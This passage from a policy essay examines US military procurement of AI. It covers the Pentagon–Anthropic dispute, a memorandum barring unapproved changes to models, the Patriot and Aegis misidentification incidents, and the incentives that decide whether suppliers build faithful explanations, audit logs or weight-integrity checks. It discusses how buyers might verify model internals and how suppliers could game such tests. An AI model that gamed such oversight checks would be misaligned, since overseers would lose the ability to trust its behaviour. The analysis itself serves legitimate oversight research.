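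On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The military could not immediately do without Claude and was still using it in Maven when the war with Iran began the next day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

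The June memorandum turned the department's complaint into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. Fudan University cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that connects the clause on disabling systems to the Anthropic dispute.

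That clause could bring the military closer to white-box access, though that was not its purpose. The simplest way to stop a supplier from altering a model is to keep a fixed copy on government computers and check regularly that the weights have not changed. Staff would then have the weights, which they would need for causal interventions. But the contract might still forbid them to study the model, and comparing two copies of the weights shows only whether they differ.

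### Patriot and Aegis

Soldiers had to decide whether to trust automated targeting long before they had neural networks. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system again mistook the aircraft for a missile.

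Patriot's software followed rules that programmers had written, so engineers could have traced why it classified a Tornado as a missile, but that didn't help the crew. If a display had listed the reasons (a steep descent, high speed and no friendly signal), the crew might have remembered that a returning aircraft with a broken transmitter looks much the same. But with a minute to decide, they might instead have taken the list as grounds to fire.

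Teaching the crew beforehand which situations led Patriot to make this mistake would probably have helped more. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for many years, later wrote that tests well before the war had revealed problems with how it classified aircraft, but that the Army had neither fixed them nor adequately prepared crews for them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews needed more involvement and control.

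The usual contrast is with Aegis, the Navy's automated system for defending ships. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes how Aegis crews decide in advance which kinds of track the system may engage and how much it may do without them. They test and practise these settings, and the captain is responsible for them. Crews understand the system mostly through this preparation, so they need less explanation from a screen during an attack.

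The contrast between Patriot and Aegis is useful but has limits. A warship has a senior commander on board and often more experienced operators than a Patriot battery. Aegis crews have also shot down aircraft by mistake. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

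These cases give some support to the directive's emphasis on training, testing and clear controls. They also show a gap in its coverage, because a supervised Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt from the senior review.

### What each pressure favours

The American documents show several pressures on buyers and suppliers. The effects of these pressures on the choice of methods are harder to document, so the last column of the table is inference.

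| Pressure | What is documented | Methods it probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers see the interface | Operators must understand it, but no rule sets a test of faithfulness | Attribution displays and fluent written reasons |
| Suppliers guard internals | OpenAI described cloud-only access | Black-box tests and attribution from outputs alone |
| Deadlines are short | New models are due within 30 days of release | Automated tests and confidence scores |
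| Use determines funding | Usage and mission impact principally decide future resources | Explanations that encourage people to use the system |
| Commanders remain accountable | The June memorandum keeps responsibility at every level of command | Audit logs |
| Buyers fear hidden changes | Suppliers may not materially modify systems without approval | Checks that weights are unchanged, perhaps mechanistic tools |

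Suppose two companies offer truck classifiers with equal accuracy. One company's saliency maps depend on what the network computed, while the other's mostly trace the outline of the truck. Officers at a demonstration may prefer the second, because its maps look cleaner. The first company has no commercial reason to make its maps faithful unless:

q × V > c

Here V is the profit from the contract, c is the cost of making the explanations faithful, and q is how much faithfulness raises the company's chance of winning. If the profit is $20 million and the cost is $1 million, faithfulness has to raise that chance by more than five percentage points to justify its cost. When the buyer only watches a demonstration, q is about zero, and could be negative if faithful maps look messier, so the company would do better to spend the $1 million on the interface.

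A buyer could change this by repeating Adebayo and colleagues' check with scrambled weights. The check takes little compute, but the buyer needs either the weights or a supplier willing to run it under supervision. Without either, the buyer can still use methods such as LIME, which need only inputs and outputs. Secrecy therefore favours those methods over causal interventions, even when the buyer would rather know the mechanism. Suppliers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, and the White House wants agencies to help companies protect their most advanced models from foreign copying.

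Deadlines are another obstacle for mechanistic methods. At the pace Anthropic's researchers reported, a specialist might read three attribution graphs a day, or about 60 in the roughly 20 working days of Hegseth's 30-day window. Perhaps a quarter of them would be informative. In the same time, a test team could run many thousands of prompts automatically. The team could rerun them all on the next model, while the specialist would have to check whether any of the old findings still held. Faster tools would narrow the gap, but the specialist would still have a new model to check every few months.

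Programme managers have reason to regard testing as an obstacle. GAO found that Pentagon testing plays a reactive role, and programmes have blamed delays on problems found in tests. A manager who is behind schedule will probably prefer evidence the system produces anyway, such as logs and confidence scores, to a new investigation that might find another problem. Experiments on reliance found that confidence scores can be very useful, but they are useful only if somebody has checked them against results.

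Funding based on use could reward the wrong kind of explanation. In the earlier example, two analysts each reviewed 100 marks, and the analyst who accepted 92 made fewer good decisions than the one who accepted 75. If the department counted accepted marks as use, an explanation that made analysts more careful would look like a failure. Hegseth's second measure, mission impact, could correct this if evaluators counted mistaken strikes and missed launchers. The strategy leaves the details to the digital and AI office.

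Explanation can also help an organisation assign blame. Suppose the classifier displays its reasons, the analyst clicks "accept" and the strike kills civilians. The log will show that the analyst saw the reasons and had a chance to object. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. A supplier or senior officer worried about an inquiry has an incentive to store what the analyst saw and clicked, but less incentive to store the network's activations, which might reveal that the displayed reasons were false.

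The same log could protect the analyst if it showed that no warning had appeared, and investigators need records either way. The British directive, JSP 936, also requires records but mostly just recommends explanations, so the preference for records is not unique to the United States. Records are relatively easy to specify in a contract, and an inspector can easily check whether they exist.

### Could a large buyer demand more?

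The department can change these pressures, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they are permanent. In 2026 it demanded faster delivery, objectivity benchmarks and permission for any lawful use, and the White House added a ban on unapproved changes. A customer that imposes such terms could also demand evidence about a model's internals. If it did, suppliers would hire people to produce that evidence, and independent companies might start selling tools for producing it.

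A supplier could meet this demand without handing over the weights. Government evaluators could visit its secure facility, choose 50 pictures of trucks and launchers, and predict how the classifier's labels would change when engineers switched off particular groups of activations. The engineers would then switch off those groups while the evaluators watched, and the buyer would learn whether the classifier used the proposed mechanism on those pictures. Given the arithmetic above, even a modest effect on who wins the contract could justify the expense.

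The department's leverage depends on the supplier. A company that makes truck classifiers for armies has few other customers and would probably agree. Anthropic was prepared to lose a contract worth up to $200 million over terms it disliked, and most of its revenue came from elsewhere. The White House wants several suppliers for advanced models, which strengthens the department's position but gives government evaluators more models to examine. If four companies each released three major models a year, evaluators would have twelve to examine.

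A procurement officer also needs a test to put in the contract. "The explanation must be faithful" is too vague for a supplier to price or an inspector to enforce, but "the label must change as predicted in 45 of 50 interventions" can at least be measured. Engineers might learn to pass such a test without making explanations faithful in general, so evaluators would have to keep choosing new cases. AI Forge could supply better tests if its projects succeed, and the June memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on steerability and controllability, which could pay for related work. Until a programme adopts such a test, the supplier of the truck classifier can meet most of the American requirements with good documentation, a clear interface and adequate test results.
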